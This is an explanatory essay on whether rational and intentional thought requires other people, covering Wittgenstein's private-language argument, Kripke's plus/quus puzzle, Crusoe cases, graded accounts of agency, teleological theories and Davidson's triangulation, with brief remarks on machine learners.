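# Does thinking require other people? The social view of rational and intentional thought, and what it implies for machines

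## What the social view claims

The social view of thought is the claim that rational and intentional thought depends on interaction with others who hold the thinker to norms. Some defenders claim only that children learn to reason with other people, while others claim that a mind that had never dealt with another mind could not think at all. Much of the modern dispute began among readers of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), who disagreed over whether he took language to be necessarily social or merely capable of being shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* dates that disagreement to 1954, and the dispute continues. Pettit argues in *When minds converse* (2025) that human minds are special because humans can speak, rather than the reverse, and he answers a first round of critics in *Reply to commentators on When minds converse* (2026).

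Suppose a creature that has grown up alone hunts hares. It remembers where it found hares last autumn, goes back to that hillside, finds none and tries the riverbank instead. When a fresh track leads one way and a scent comes from the other, it looks again before it moves. O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, a review of Pettit's book, uses a similar double-checking hunter to argue that care with evidence can be useful even when nobody is around to disagree. Such a hunter will catch more than a rival that jumps from one option to the next.

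According to the social view, the hunter lacks anyone who could tell it that it was wrong. It goes hungry when some of its guesses fail, but going hungry is not the same as being judged wrong. Defenders of the view think that without such judgments, the hunter's guesses can succeed or fail, but there is no standard by which they are correct or incorrect. Some conclude that the hunter has no beliefs at all, others only that it cannot answer for the beliefs it has. Opponents think that a hunter can be corrected as well by finding no prey on a hillside as by a teacher.

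### Aboutness, norms and full agency

Intentionality is the property a mental state has of being about something. For example, the belief that it is raining is about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* distinguishes this property from intending to do something, since hopes, fears and beliefs have it as well as intentions. The hunter's expectation of hares on the hillside seems to have intentionality too, and it would be about hares even if there were none there.

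How much that concedes depends on how strict the test for intentional thought is. Dennett's test, in *Conditions of Personhood*, is very lenient. Anything counts as an "intentional system" if an observer can successfully predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He accepts that a chess computer qualifies, and that a potted ivy growing round a corner towards the light just barely does too. The hunter passes this test easily. Most defenders of the social view require a norm as well as predictability.

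A norm is a standard that makes a response correct or mistaken, not just usual or unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2". Continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule, while 13, 19, 20 does not. A person who always writes 13 after 10 is mistaken, even though that is their usual response. Mental states can also accord or fail to accord with something. If you believe the cat is on the mat, its being on the mat accords with your belief, and its being on the roof does not. Arguments about rules therefore bear on thought in general. If following a rule requires other people, having a belief might too.

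The step from rules to beliefs is open to challenge, however. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that beliefs are true or false and that words are applied correctly or incorrectly. Philosophers disagree about whether this creates obligations, so that a speaker who means *blue* by "blue" ought to use the word in a certain way. If it doesn't, a creature's states could have truth conditions without the creature having any obligations, and an argument that starts from obligations would not show that the hunter's states are about nothing.

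Acting in line with a pattern also differs from following a rule. Kusch (2002), in *Normativity and Community*, illustrates the difference with the escalators of the London Underground, where the rule is to stand on the right and walk on the left. Londoners learn the rule from the signs. Many tourists cannot read the signs but stand on the right anyway. They act in accordance with the rule without following it, because following a rule requires knowing, at some level, both what one is doing and what one is supposed to do. "Pattern-governed" behaviour falls between the two. Waggish's blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule* reproduces a 1974 definition of it by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars: behaviour that shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened what fits the pattern and extinguished what does not, without anyone intending the pattern. The hunter's habits may well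 be pattern-governed. They were trained by hunger, so they are not accidental, as the tourists' standing on the right is. Much of the dispute is about whether such training could ever amount to a grasp of what one is supposed to do.

Full agency is the capacity to assess one's own beliefs and aims by reasons, revise them accordingly and answer for them. If answering for a belief means answering *to somebody*, then a creature with no company lacks full agency by definition, and the social view is right on this point but only trivially. The harder question is whether the hunter could ask itself if it had good reason to expect hares, or if hares were worth the climb, and change its mind because of the answer.

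### The versions of the claim

On one version of the social view, a thinker needs other people to have any contentful state, that is, any state that is about something. On another, a creature can register its surroundings alone but needs others before it can hold beliefs and grasp that they may be false. The hunter changes course when it finds the slope bare, but this doesn't show whether it takes its earlier expectation to have been *mistaken* or has simply replaced it with a new one. The American philosopher Donald Davidson denied that a creature has beliefs at all unless it grasps that they may be false. He concluded, according to Kibble's summary in *Communication Breakdown*, that rationality is a social trait that only communicators have. The most modest version grants the hunter beliefs, and even some sense of error, and claims only that it needs others for full agency.

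Each of these can be a constitutive claim or a developmental one. The constitutive claim is that social relations are part of what thinking is, so solitary thought is impossible in principle. The developmental claim is that humans in fact acquire rational thought through social interaction, which leaves open other ways of acquiring it. Marriage is social in the constitutive sense, because having a spouse is part of being married. Swimming is social only in the developmental sense, because most people learn it from someone else but a person could learn it alone. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) draws a related distinction for language, between the thesis that humans need it to develop some of their cognitive processes and the thesis that it is the vehicle of some of their thoughts.

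| What a thinker needs others for | Constitutive claim | Developmental claim |
|---|---|---|
| Any contentful state | Outside all social relations, no state of a creature is about anything, however clever its behaviour | Humans come to have contentful states only through dealings with others |
| Beliefs with a grasp that they may be false | A creature outside all social relations cannot take itself to be mistaken | Humans learn from others that a belief can be wrong; another creature might find this out alone |
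| Full agency | Assessing, revising and answering for one's beliefs and aims is possible only among others | Humans learn to weigh reasons because others ask for them; another creature might come to it differently |

Full agency requires beliefs, and beliefs require content, so anyone who accepts the constitutive claim in the top row must also accept it in the rows below. Someone who accepts it only for full agency can still say that the hunter has many beliefs.

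Different evidence also bears on the two columns. A machine that learned alone and plainly met the condition in some row would refute the constitutive claim in that row, but it would not refute the developmental claim, which is about humans. Studies of how children learn bear directly on the right-hand column and only weakly on the left, because some other creature might be able to acquire alone a capacity that every child gets from others. A determined defender of the constitutive claim can also decline to call a solitary creature's intelligent behavior thinking, so no observation settles the matter without an argument about what thinking consists in.

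The split between the columns is older than the current debate. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *idea* of laws. This is a forerunner of the distinction between according with a rule and following one. Kant's reasoner needs norms but can give the law to itself. G. W. F. Hegel made the constitutive claim that other people are necessary, arguing in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that self-consciousness exists only in being recognised by another self-consciousness. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead, whose lectures appeared as *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), thought that a person comes to have a self by adopting other people's attitudes towards their own conduct. One can read this as an account of how selves arise or of what they are.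 The theory of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who wrote in the same period, belongs mostly in the developmental column. As Colas and colleagues describe it, adults direct a child's attention, explain things and suggest plans, and the child gradually learns to do this for itself, first by talking aloud and later in silent inner speech.

### The lifelong solitary and the castaway

Daniel Defoe's Robinson Crusoe comes up constantly in this literature and causes much confusion. He grew up in England among people who taught him to talk and count, before a shipwreck left him alone. Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, points out that it is not puzzling that such a person can follow rules. People do their income tax alone, and a castaway would keep his English and arithmetic, at least for a time. The puzzle concerns what Malcolm calls the "forever-solitary person", who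 never belonged to any human society. Malcolm thought that such a being could not have a language, just as it could not buy and sell. His opponents Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought that a practice has to be one that others *could* share, but that nobody else needs to actually share it.

A lifelong solitary is a thinker who has never interacted with anyone, so a castaway who grew up among people doesn't count. A human could hardly meet this definition, because an infant dies if nobody feeds it. *Solitary rule-following* (1992) therefore asks about someone who has lived in as much isolation as physical survival allows, and reports that the question divided philosophers as sharply then as it had thirty years earlier.

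The castaway example is still useful for one purpose, separating past contact from present contact. Kusch distinguishes being physically alone from being socially alone. A person working in an empty house is only physically alone, because they still expect praise and blame and make plans that involve others. A child raised by wolves would be alone in both ways. Kusch finds that intuitions differ about Crusoe, who spends twenty-six years without human contact. He ranks versions of the claim that rules need a community by how much social contact they require. The past-tense version, which he calls the most common among people who hold that claim, requires only that a person once took part in a group that followed rules. On the strongest present-tense version, which Kusch himself defends, a person can follow a rule only while taking part in a group whose other members follow that same rule.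 The least demanding versions require no contact at all, only a community, actual or imaginable, by whose standards the solitary person would count as following the rule.

The present-tense version has an awkward consequence. If twenty-six years is too long to count as a gap between meetings, then at some point on the island Crusoe stopped doing sums, even though nothing about him or his calculations need have changed that day. The past-tense version avoids this, but it still needs an explanation of why contact that ended long ago should matter to what someone is doing now. One possible answer is that a thing's history can be part of what it is. A genuine banknote, for example, is one that the right authority issued, and a perfect copy made by anyone else is a forgery. A past-tense claim can therefore be constitutive, and so differ from the developmental claim, even though both mention upbringing.

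Some philosophers see little point in debating whether a Crusoe isolated from birth is logically possible. One of them, Leslie Stevenson, whom Kusch quotes, doubted that our concepts of meaning and rule-following offer any guidance about creatures nobody has ever met. Kusch has some sympathy for this objection but still thinks the dispute can show how central other people are to our understanding of rules. The objection is also weaker now, because engineers can build learners that train without human text, human feedback or other agents, and people will have to decide how to describe what these learners do.

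### Agency as a matter of degree

The main rival to the social view treats agency as a bundle of individual capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, set out seven dimensions:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, one's own state and the behaviours available.
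2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals or values, and spending internal resources on them.
3. Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of expected value or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: working out and carrying through sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when outcomes differ from expectations and revising the expectations.
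7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

On this view, agency varies along many dimensions, and asking for something's profile across them is more useful than asking whether it is *really* an agent. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a sponge larva is an agent. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to anchor on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up also counts as an agent. The hare hunter would rank far above both, with some ability on all seven counts.

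Chai and Railton bring in other people at the level of "more sophisticated agency". Its capacities include self-regulation in light of norms, episodic memory, logical reasoning, self-reflection, communication and joint planning with other agents, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want). They also concede that even solitary thinking typically uses language, and that the symbols of a language get their meaning from a complex social environment. This is a significant concession about human thinkers, but it does not make other people a requirement for agency as such, and the word "typically" leaves room for thinking without language.

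*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) surveys several accounts that also break agency into features such as autonomy, adaptability, efficacy and planning. One account it cites counts sociality among four pillars of agency. But the philosopher Christian List, in Fourie's summary, requires only states that represent how things are, states that represent how the agent would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. The hunter has all three on any ordinary reading of its behaviour.

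A defender of the social view can accept every one of these profiles and still object that no amount of the seven capacities adds up to a norm. Defenders of solitary agency propose sources of norms that don't require other people. One is survival. Fourie describes "enactivist" accounts, which ground agency in the organisation of living things and hold that an organism's own conditions of existence set norms for it. By that standard, a hunter that eats a poisonous berry has done badly whether or not anyone is watching. But doing badly is different from being wrong, since a hare that bolts at every rustle is mistaken about foxes most of the time and may live longer for it. Another proposed source is causation, on which a state means what regularly causes it, roughly as smoke means fire. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, notes that causal theories have had great difficulty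 explaining how a state can misrepresent, and a state that cannot misrepresent is a poor model of a belief.

Chai and Railton's sixth dimension is probably the strongest candidate for error without other people, since a gap between what a creature expected and what it found looks like error. But the gap depends on what the creature expected. Suppose a creature that hunts hares has visited a hillside only at dusk and has always found hares there. Today it comes at noon and finds none. If it expected hares there at any hour, it was wrong, but if it expected them there at dusk, it was not wrong and has learned something about noon. Its earlier visits fit both descriptions of its expectation equally well.

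## The argument from rule-following: what makes a response a mistake?

Whether the hunter was wrong about the empty hillside depends on what it had expected, and its earlier visits don't settle what that was. Wittgenstein noticed the same difficulty about people who follow rules, and the American philosopher Saul Kripke later wrote the most widely discussed account of it. The difficulty supports the social view if a response can be a mistake only by some standard, a creature on its own can't supply that standard, and a group can. Almost everybody accepts the need for a standard, but people disagree about whether individuals lack one and whether groups can supply it any better.

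### Seeming right and being right

Wittgenstein imagined someone who keeps a diary of a sensation and writes "S" whenever it occurs. Nobody else could learn what "S" means, even in principle, because only the diarist has access to the sensation that defines it. Wittgenstein called this a private language, as distinct from a secret code, which other people could crack.

If the diarist writes "S" today and means by it whatever sort of sensation they are having now, nothing could make the entry wrong. If "S" means the sensation they first called "S", there must have been a definite link between sign and sensation for them to remember, and their only evidence of that link is a present impression of having made it. Wittgenstein compared checking the entry against this impression to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its story is true. He concluded that whatever seems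 right to the diarist is right, so it makes no sense to talk about "right" here.

Many readers took the point to be that memory is unreliable, and replied that it is just as unreliable when people talk about tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that reading, because a fallible memory would be enough if there were something for it to get right or wrong. But concentrating on a feeling and making a mark doesn't yet establish any way of using the mark, so there may be nothing to remember.

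This is less of a problem for the hare hunter than it seems. The diarist writes only about inner sensations and may be something like a disembodied soul, whereas the hunter lives among hills and hares that exist whatever it thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a Crusoe isolated from birth. His world is independent of his impressions, and he can remember or forget what happens in it, including the occasions on which he named something. Wittgenstein even let the diarist discover that "S" goes with a rise in blood pressure on a gauge. "S" then has a use that can go wrong, but other people could learn that use. So the diary argument rules out a language that nobody else *could* understand, but not one that nobody else happens to share, and the social view needs a different argument.

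### Plus and quus

Kripke offered an argument from rule-following in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorsed neither the sceptical argument nor the solution that follows it.

Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (Everybody has some limit like this, and 57 keeps the example simple.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out like this:

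- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

In the last row, 68 is not smaller than 57, so the "otherwise" line applies and the answer is 5. If you have always meant quus by "+" and want to keep using it that way, you should say 5.

The sceptic asks which function your word "plus" stood for, and accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 whatever you meant by the word. The question is whether any fact settles what you meant, not how you could know it, so the sceptic can grant you a perfect memory and complete access to every fact about your past behaviour and your mind. Kripke agrees that the suggestion that you meant quus is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. That fact would have to pick out plus rather than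 quus, and also show why you are justified in saying 125 rather than just guessing.

Your past answers can't settle whether you meant plus or quus, because they all involved numbers for which the two functions agree. However many more sums you do, some version of quus will match plus on all of them and differ on numbers you haven't yet added. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) raises the same problem for language models, whose training text is also a finite record of use.

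If you reply that you were following a method rather than just producing answers, the sceptic can raise the same question about the method, and about any further rule for applying it. You might add x and y by counting out x marbles, counting out y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting the lot. The sceptic then asks what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant "quount", which agrees with counting except when one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles, and then gives 5.

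Mental images fail in much the same way. Suppose a picture of a green patch comes to mind whenever you say "green". The picture doesn't determine whether you should apply the word to green things or to "grue" things, which are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Either way, you would have applied it to the same objects so far. A special feeling of meaning plus would be no better, since a feeling doesn't determine the correct answer to 68 + 57. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, regards this much as beyond dispute, but thinks Kripke's rejection of dispositions is more important and more controversial.

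### What you would have said

A disposition is what something would do in given circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. So perhaps you meant plus because you would have answered 125 if someone had asked. If this account works, it helps the defender of solitary thought, since a creature has its dispositions whether or not others are around.

Dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you are not disposed to give any answer for their sum, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, you might be disposed to give the sum of enormous numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian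 answered in 2015 that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still be an ordinary glass, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With a brain like that you would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that you are capable of being world champion as you are.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose someone always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means plus and gets it wrong. But if she means whatever function her dispositions match, she means some other function and gets it right every time. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to look only at what people reliably say in normal conditions, when they aren't drunk, exhausted or breathing unusual chemicals. That deals with careless slips, but a person can forget to carry even in normal conditions. Critics also ask how a description of normal conditions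 could exclude all the infinitely many functions that resemble plus without mentioning meaning.

Kripke's main objection was that a disposition is a fact about what you *will* say, while what you mean is supposed to bear on what you *should* say. He thought almost all the other objections to dispositions came down to this one.

These are good objections to the simple theory, but they don't prove that nothing about an individual could determine what that person means. The American philosopher David Lewis held that adding is more natural than quadding, which has an extra clause, and that this makes plus the better candidate for what you meant. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Other philosophers treat meaning plus as a basic fact that nothing else explains. Kripke called this desperate, although he allowed that it might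 be irrefutable. John McDowell thinks the puzzle rests on the false assumption that whatever is in your mind needs interpreting before it can apply to anything. Without that assumption, the regress from "plus" to "count" and so on never starts. If any of these replies works for a person considered alone, we don't need other people to explain what makes a response a mistake.

### Kripke's appeal to agreement

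Kripke reads Wittgenstein as conceding that no fact makes it true that you meant plus, and as asking instead when people are entitled to *say* that someone means plus, and why saying so is useful. We say it of Jones if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums, and if his errors look like slips in our own procedure and not like answering 5. This is useful because anyone who sends a grocer a note for five red apples wants a grocer who counts as they do. On this reading, there is no deeper explanation for why people agree in such things.

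If we consider a person in isolation, we can judge their answers only by what they feel inclined to say. When Crusoe, alone on his island, confidently calls a blue thing "green", nobody gives a different answer. Kripke writes that the notion of a rule guiding him "can have no substantive content". Once Crusoe has neighbours, his confidence is no longer the only standard, because they can reject his answer.

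However, someone who lives alone need not be "considered in isolation". Kripke allowed that we can call a man on a desert island a rule-follower if we apply our own tests to him and so, in a sense, take him into our community. The hare hunter might also pass such tests if somebody watched it for long enough, without ever having to meet the person watching. So even if Kripke's solution is right, it supports only the least demanding version of the view that rules need a community, which is much weaker than the claim that a thinker needs others who hold it to norms.

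### Is a group any better off?

Blackburn objects that a community has the same problems as Crusoe. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, all the sums that all people are disposed to do are still finite in number, so the community's behaviour also fits both plus and some version of quus. And if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, then whatever seems right to everybody is right too. Boghossian pressed the point about error by noting that bad light or a good disguise fools anyone with ordinary human eyes. A whole village can therefore mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, and if the village's verdict is the standard, they are correct to call it a horse.

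Defenders of Kripke can answer that he described when people may say that Jones means plus, not what makes it true, so he never identified what is correct with what the community says. This is a fair reading, and it deals with the cow example. But the convention for saying "Jones means plus" is itself a rule, and the sceptic can raise the same doubt about it. Perhaps the rule people have always followed is to say this about those who agree with them until some date, and about those who disagree with them afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this type of argument against theories on which talk about meaning doesn't state facts. If nothing settles which rule the community is following, its agreement can't settle anything about Jones. If something does, Kripke's defenders need to explain why it couldn't also settle which rule a single person is following.

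A group does make disagreement possible. One person's answer can differ from everyone else's, which gives a practical use to the distinction between "it seems right to her" and "it is right". This advantage would be enough to establish the social view if nothing else could provide it.

### Crusoe and his earlier self

According to Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, the dispute of 1954 began with a symposium between Alfred Ayer and Rush Rhees. Ayer imagined a Crusoe left on his island as an infant, who grows up and invents words for the birds and plants. He may mistake one bird for another and notice later. He can rely only on his own powers of recognition, but Ayer argued that everyone else is in the same position. If you check your use of a word by asking a friend, you have to recognise the sounds the friend makes, and if every act of recognition needed a further check,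 no check would ever finish. Rhees thought that this Crusoe would have only regular habits of making noises. A noise has a meaning only if one can use it wrongly, and according to Rhees this is possible only in a way of life that people share.

Ayer seems right that we still have to trust our own judgment when we ask other people. Rhees is right that a regular habit isn't yet a rule, but it takes more argument to show that only other people could turn a habit into a rule.

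Crusoe's past self could perhaps take the place of a neighbour. Blackburn suggests that Crusoe can interact with the signs he made earlier, and Baker and Hacker hold that a practice requires many occasions, not many people. Suppose he cuts a cross into every tree whose fruit has made him ill. A year later he mistakes one of them for a safe tree, finds the cross and leaves the fruit alone. The cross stays where it is whatever he now remembers, so it is an independent check on his memory, unlike a second copy of the morning paper used to check the first.

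A defender of the social view can reply that when an old cross and a new judgment conflict, Crusoe alone decides which to trust, so he is still judge in his own case. He could also decide that crosses now mean something else, and nobody would be there to call this a mistake. Both points are true, but a community is in the same position when it reverses an old verdict. A neighbour's "no" can also be as ambiguous as an upset stomach. Crusoe learns from it that he did something wrong, but not which of the many rules that fit his behaviour he has broken.

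The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise. Chess is essentially a game for two, yet people can play it against themselves, as long as nobody takes those games for the standard case. Language could be essentially social in the same way, with a lifelong Crusoe's signs as an odd case at the edge. This may well be what Wittgenstein thought, but it gives up the constitutive claim about individual thinkers, since it admits that the odd case is possible. (Davidson refused to credit such a Crusoe with a language, though not because he thought that speakers must share rules.)

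### Standards from functions and goals

Teleological accounts base the standard for a mistake on what a thing is for. A heart that doesn't pump blood is defective, whether or not anyone has noticed. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan extended this idea to thought, arguing that natural selection gave the mechanisms that form beliefs the function of producing states that match the world. A belief that doesn't match the world has gone wrong in roughly the way a failing heart has. Because this kind of error depends on ancestry, a creature could make it without having any companions.

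A sceptic will ask whether selection can distinguish plus from quus, since our ancestors' lives were also finite. Millikan answered in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). A male hoverfly chasing a mate turns by an angle that depends on how fast the target's image crosses its eye. One could invent a deviant rule that matches the usual one at every speed its ancestors met and makes an exception elsewhere. But the exception never helped an ancestor catch a mate, so it doesn't help explain why the mechanism survived. This answer is good if there is a fact about which rule explains the mechanism's survival, and here Millikan is close to Lewis's idea that some rules are more natural than others. The answer is also more convincing for inherited abilities than for addition, which is a learned skill, so she has to derive its function from the functions of the learning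 mechanisms.

David Papineau accepts the biology but doesn't think it yields norms. In his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), he points out that even if evolution designed human knuckles for hitting people, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to hit people. He thinks selection fixes what a belief is about and when it is true, but that people ought to seek the truth only if they have a moral or personal reason to care about it. He describes an elderly man who avoids evidence about his chance of getting cancer, because the truth would upset him and he could do nothing about it. The man isn't doing what true beliefs would require, but he doesn't want them, and Papineau can't see what other obligation he is breaking.

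Philosophers who build norms into content can reply that the man is breaking a norm of judgment, which is different from morality and self-interest. Papineau admits that this reply is consistent, but he doubts that anyone has explained why such a norm should move us. An advantage of his own position is that it allows animals and infants to have beliefs without following any norms of judgment. But it works only if some theory can explain content without norms, and he doesn't try to prove that one can. He also concedes to the social view that to assert something, as opposed to guessing or joking, one has to belong to a group that accepts a rule about saying only what is true, and that a person can have the concept of arthritis partly because other speakers do. So he thinks that some thoughts depend on other people, but that thought in general does not.

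The philosopher Mark Okrent finds the standard for a mistake in the creature's own goals. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* he compares a lion with an iron bar. The bar responds to water vapour more reliably than the lion responds to buffalo, since it always rusts. But the lion's response depends on its goal. If it is hunting and the buffalo is upwind, it crouches in the long grass. If it isn't hungry, it may do nothing. If it misjudges where the buffalo is, it does what would have made sense had it been right, and this is a mistake relative to the lion's own goal. Okrent doesn't credit everything that has goals with beliefs. He excludes wasps, for example, and requires an animal to act flexibly in new conditions and correct its mistakes.

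Okrent also turns the rule regress against the social view. Not every rule can be explicit, because each would need another rule for applying it. Brandom therefore looks to unspoken norms, which arise when members of a group treat one another's behaviour as correct or incorrect. The obvious way to do that is by reward and punishment. But if a punishment is anything that makes the behaviour rarer, then whatever people do after their training is what the training produced, and nobody can break the norm. To leave room for failure, a punishment has to be something creatures want to avoid, so they must have wants before they have norms. Okrent still grants that speaking a language and acting on explicit principles require correction by others, so he accepts something close to the social view for full agency.

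One reply is that the lion has no reasons of its own, and human interpreters supply them by treating it as if it could give reasons to itself. Okrent thinks this confuses what it takes to understand something with what it takes for it to exist. Nobody can explain "pleasant" without mentioning creatures that feel pleasure, but a warm breeze would still be pleasant in a world without them, because they would enjoy it if they were there. A harder problem for him is how finely goals can fix content. He says a lion that eats poisoned meat wanted it as meat and not as poison, which seems right, since the meat feeds it and the poison doesn't. But the same reasoning doesn't decide whether the lion perceives *a buffalo* or *a large grazing animal*, because it gets fed either way.

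### Does meaning create obligations?

Kripke also demanded that a theory of meaning explain what a speaker *should* say. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, and separately Anandi Hattiangadi, reject this demand, denying that conditions of correct use by themselves oblige a speaker to do anything. A witness who lies that a car was green has said something false and perhaps done something wrong, but she has not misused the word "green". Her lie works only because she means by "green" what everybody else does. Engel (2000), in *Wherein Lies the Normative Dimension in Meaning and Mental Content?*, mentions thermometers, which are accurate or inaccurate as a plain matter of fact. Engel takes a middle position. He argues that meaning *cat* by "cat" doesn't commit you to anything, but that anybody who interprets what you say has to respect certain standards of correctness.

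Glüer and Wikforss also distinguish between norms that result from meaning and norms that produce it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts this distinction. The social view needs norms of the second kind, but examples like 68 + 57 don't show that any exist. Even if you ought to answer 125 because you mean plus, it doesn't follow that you came to mean plus because of an obligation, let alone one that other people placed on you.

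Daniel Whiting defends the normative side by making the obligations weaker. A speaker has an obligation not to apply words incorrectly, he argues, but other considerations can outweigh it, so the lying witness has broken a semantic obligation, perhaps for a good reason. Laurier, in *What does intentional normativism require?*, argues that most of the attacks address the wrong claim. A statement can involve the idea of obligation without imposing one on anyone. "If you ought to pay, the shop will send a bill" can be true when nobody owes anything. Statements about what people believe might be normative in this weaker way if nobody can explain what a belief is without mentioning what believers ought to think. Showing that such statements impose no obligations wouldn't refute that. But Laurier is only clarifying the claim, and someone would still have to show that it is true of belief.

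The quus problem remains even if meaning imposes no obligations. Something must still make it true that "+" takes 68 and 57 to 125 and not to 5. The difficulties about enormous numbers and about the woman who forgets to carry are as serious as before. So those who deny that meaning is normative must still explain what fixes content, but they have removed the main reason to expect the explanation to mention anyone who holds the speaker to a standard. In the hunter's case, they would have to explain what determines whether its expectation is about hares at any hour, hares at dusk, or just whatever rustles in the grass.

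## Davidson's triangulation: what fixes the object of a thought?

So far, the candidates for what the hunter expects have all been things on the hillside. Davidson thought a creature on its own has an earlier problem, because nothing about it determines whether it is responding to the hillside or to the light entering its eyes. His solution was triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses to it. Davidson's two creatures need only understand each other, whereas Kripke's community has to agree in its answers. Couto (2022) notes that Davidson thought people could understand each other without speaking the same language.

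Davidson introduced triangulation in the last paragraphs of "Rational Animals" (1982) and returned to it in more detail in 1989. James, in *Triangulating Triangulation*, complains that critics call it an argument when it is a model that Davidson used for several purposes. That seems fair, but the model supports the social view only if some argument connects them. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, finds two such arguments. One is about what makes a thought be about a particular thing, and the other is about how a creature could grasp that its thoughts may be false.

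### Which cause is the thought about?

Suppose Ana and Ben are in a room with a table, and Ana says "table". Her remark has many causes. A carpenter built the table, the table reflects light into her eyes, and her eyes send signals to her brain. Davidson held that our most basic thoughts are about whatever typically causes them. But tables, patterns of light and carpenters all regularly play a part in causing Ana to say "table", so he needed a reason to say that her thought is about the table rather than one of the other causes.

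Ludwig sets out the reasoning in eleven steps, which come down to these:

1. Facts about how a creature interacts with its surroundings, described without mentioning thoughts or meanings, must settle what its thoughts are about.
2. To do that, they must single out one common cause of its similar responses as a better candidate than the rest.
3. If we consider a creature alone, many causes are equally good candidates, and there are also many ways to decide which of its responses are similar.
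4. When two creatures respond to each other and to their surroundings, the facts can single out a cause that their responses share.
5. Such interactions justify ascribing thoughts to the creatures only if they are complex enough to count as communication.
6. So a creature can have thoughts about its surroundings only if it is, or has been, in communication with another creature.
7. A creature that can't think about its surroundings can't think at all.

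The fourth step adds Ben, who also sees the table and says "table". The light at Ana's eyes helps cause only her remark, but the table helps cause both. If you trace the causes of each remark back into the room, the two lines meet at the table, which Davidson takes to be the object of their thoughts.

This requires Ana and Ben to be alike in some ways. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, lists three required similarities: Ana finds tables similar to one another, Ben does too, and Ben finds Ana's responses to tables similar to one another. James adds that these standards of similarity have to be inborn, and thinks many critics find triangulation baffling because they leave this out.

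Davidson didn't intend triangulation to remove every uncertainty about what a word refers to. He accepted his teacher W. V. O. Quine's argument that no evidence could show whether a speaker's word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. But they disagreed about how to translate an unknown language from scratch. Quine thought the translator should match sentences to the stimulation of the speaker's senses, while Davidson favored matching them to objects in the world.

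### How could a belief seem false to the believer?

Davidson begins his argument about error with an example. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and are surprised to find none. A loud noise can startle you even if you had no beliefs about it, but to be surprised about the coin you must notice a contrast between what you believed and what you now find. According to Davidson, noticing this contrast means having a belief about a belief, namely that your earlier one was false. He thinks that nothing can have beliefs unless it can be surprised in this way.

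Ludwig calls what follows the argument from error. Together with the claim about surprise, it goes roughly like this:

1. A creature with any thoughts has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. To have that concept, it must grasp that a belief can be false, and so that how things are doesn't depend on how it takes them to be.
4. A creature can grasp this only if something in its life gives it a use for the idea.
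5. Only communication with others gives it such a use.
6. So only a creature that is, or has been, in communication with others has thoughts.

Suppose Ben walks round the table and says, "That's not a table. It's a packing case with a cloth over it." Ben has called every other table in the house a table, so Ana has more reason to think that one of them has a false belief about this object than to think that Ben uses the word "table" differently from her. To understand Ben, Ana needs the idea that a belief can be false.

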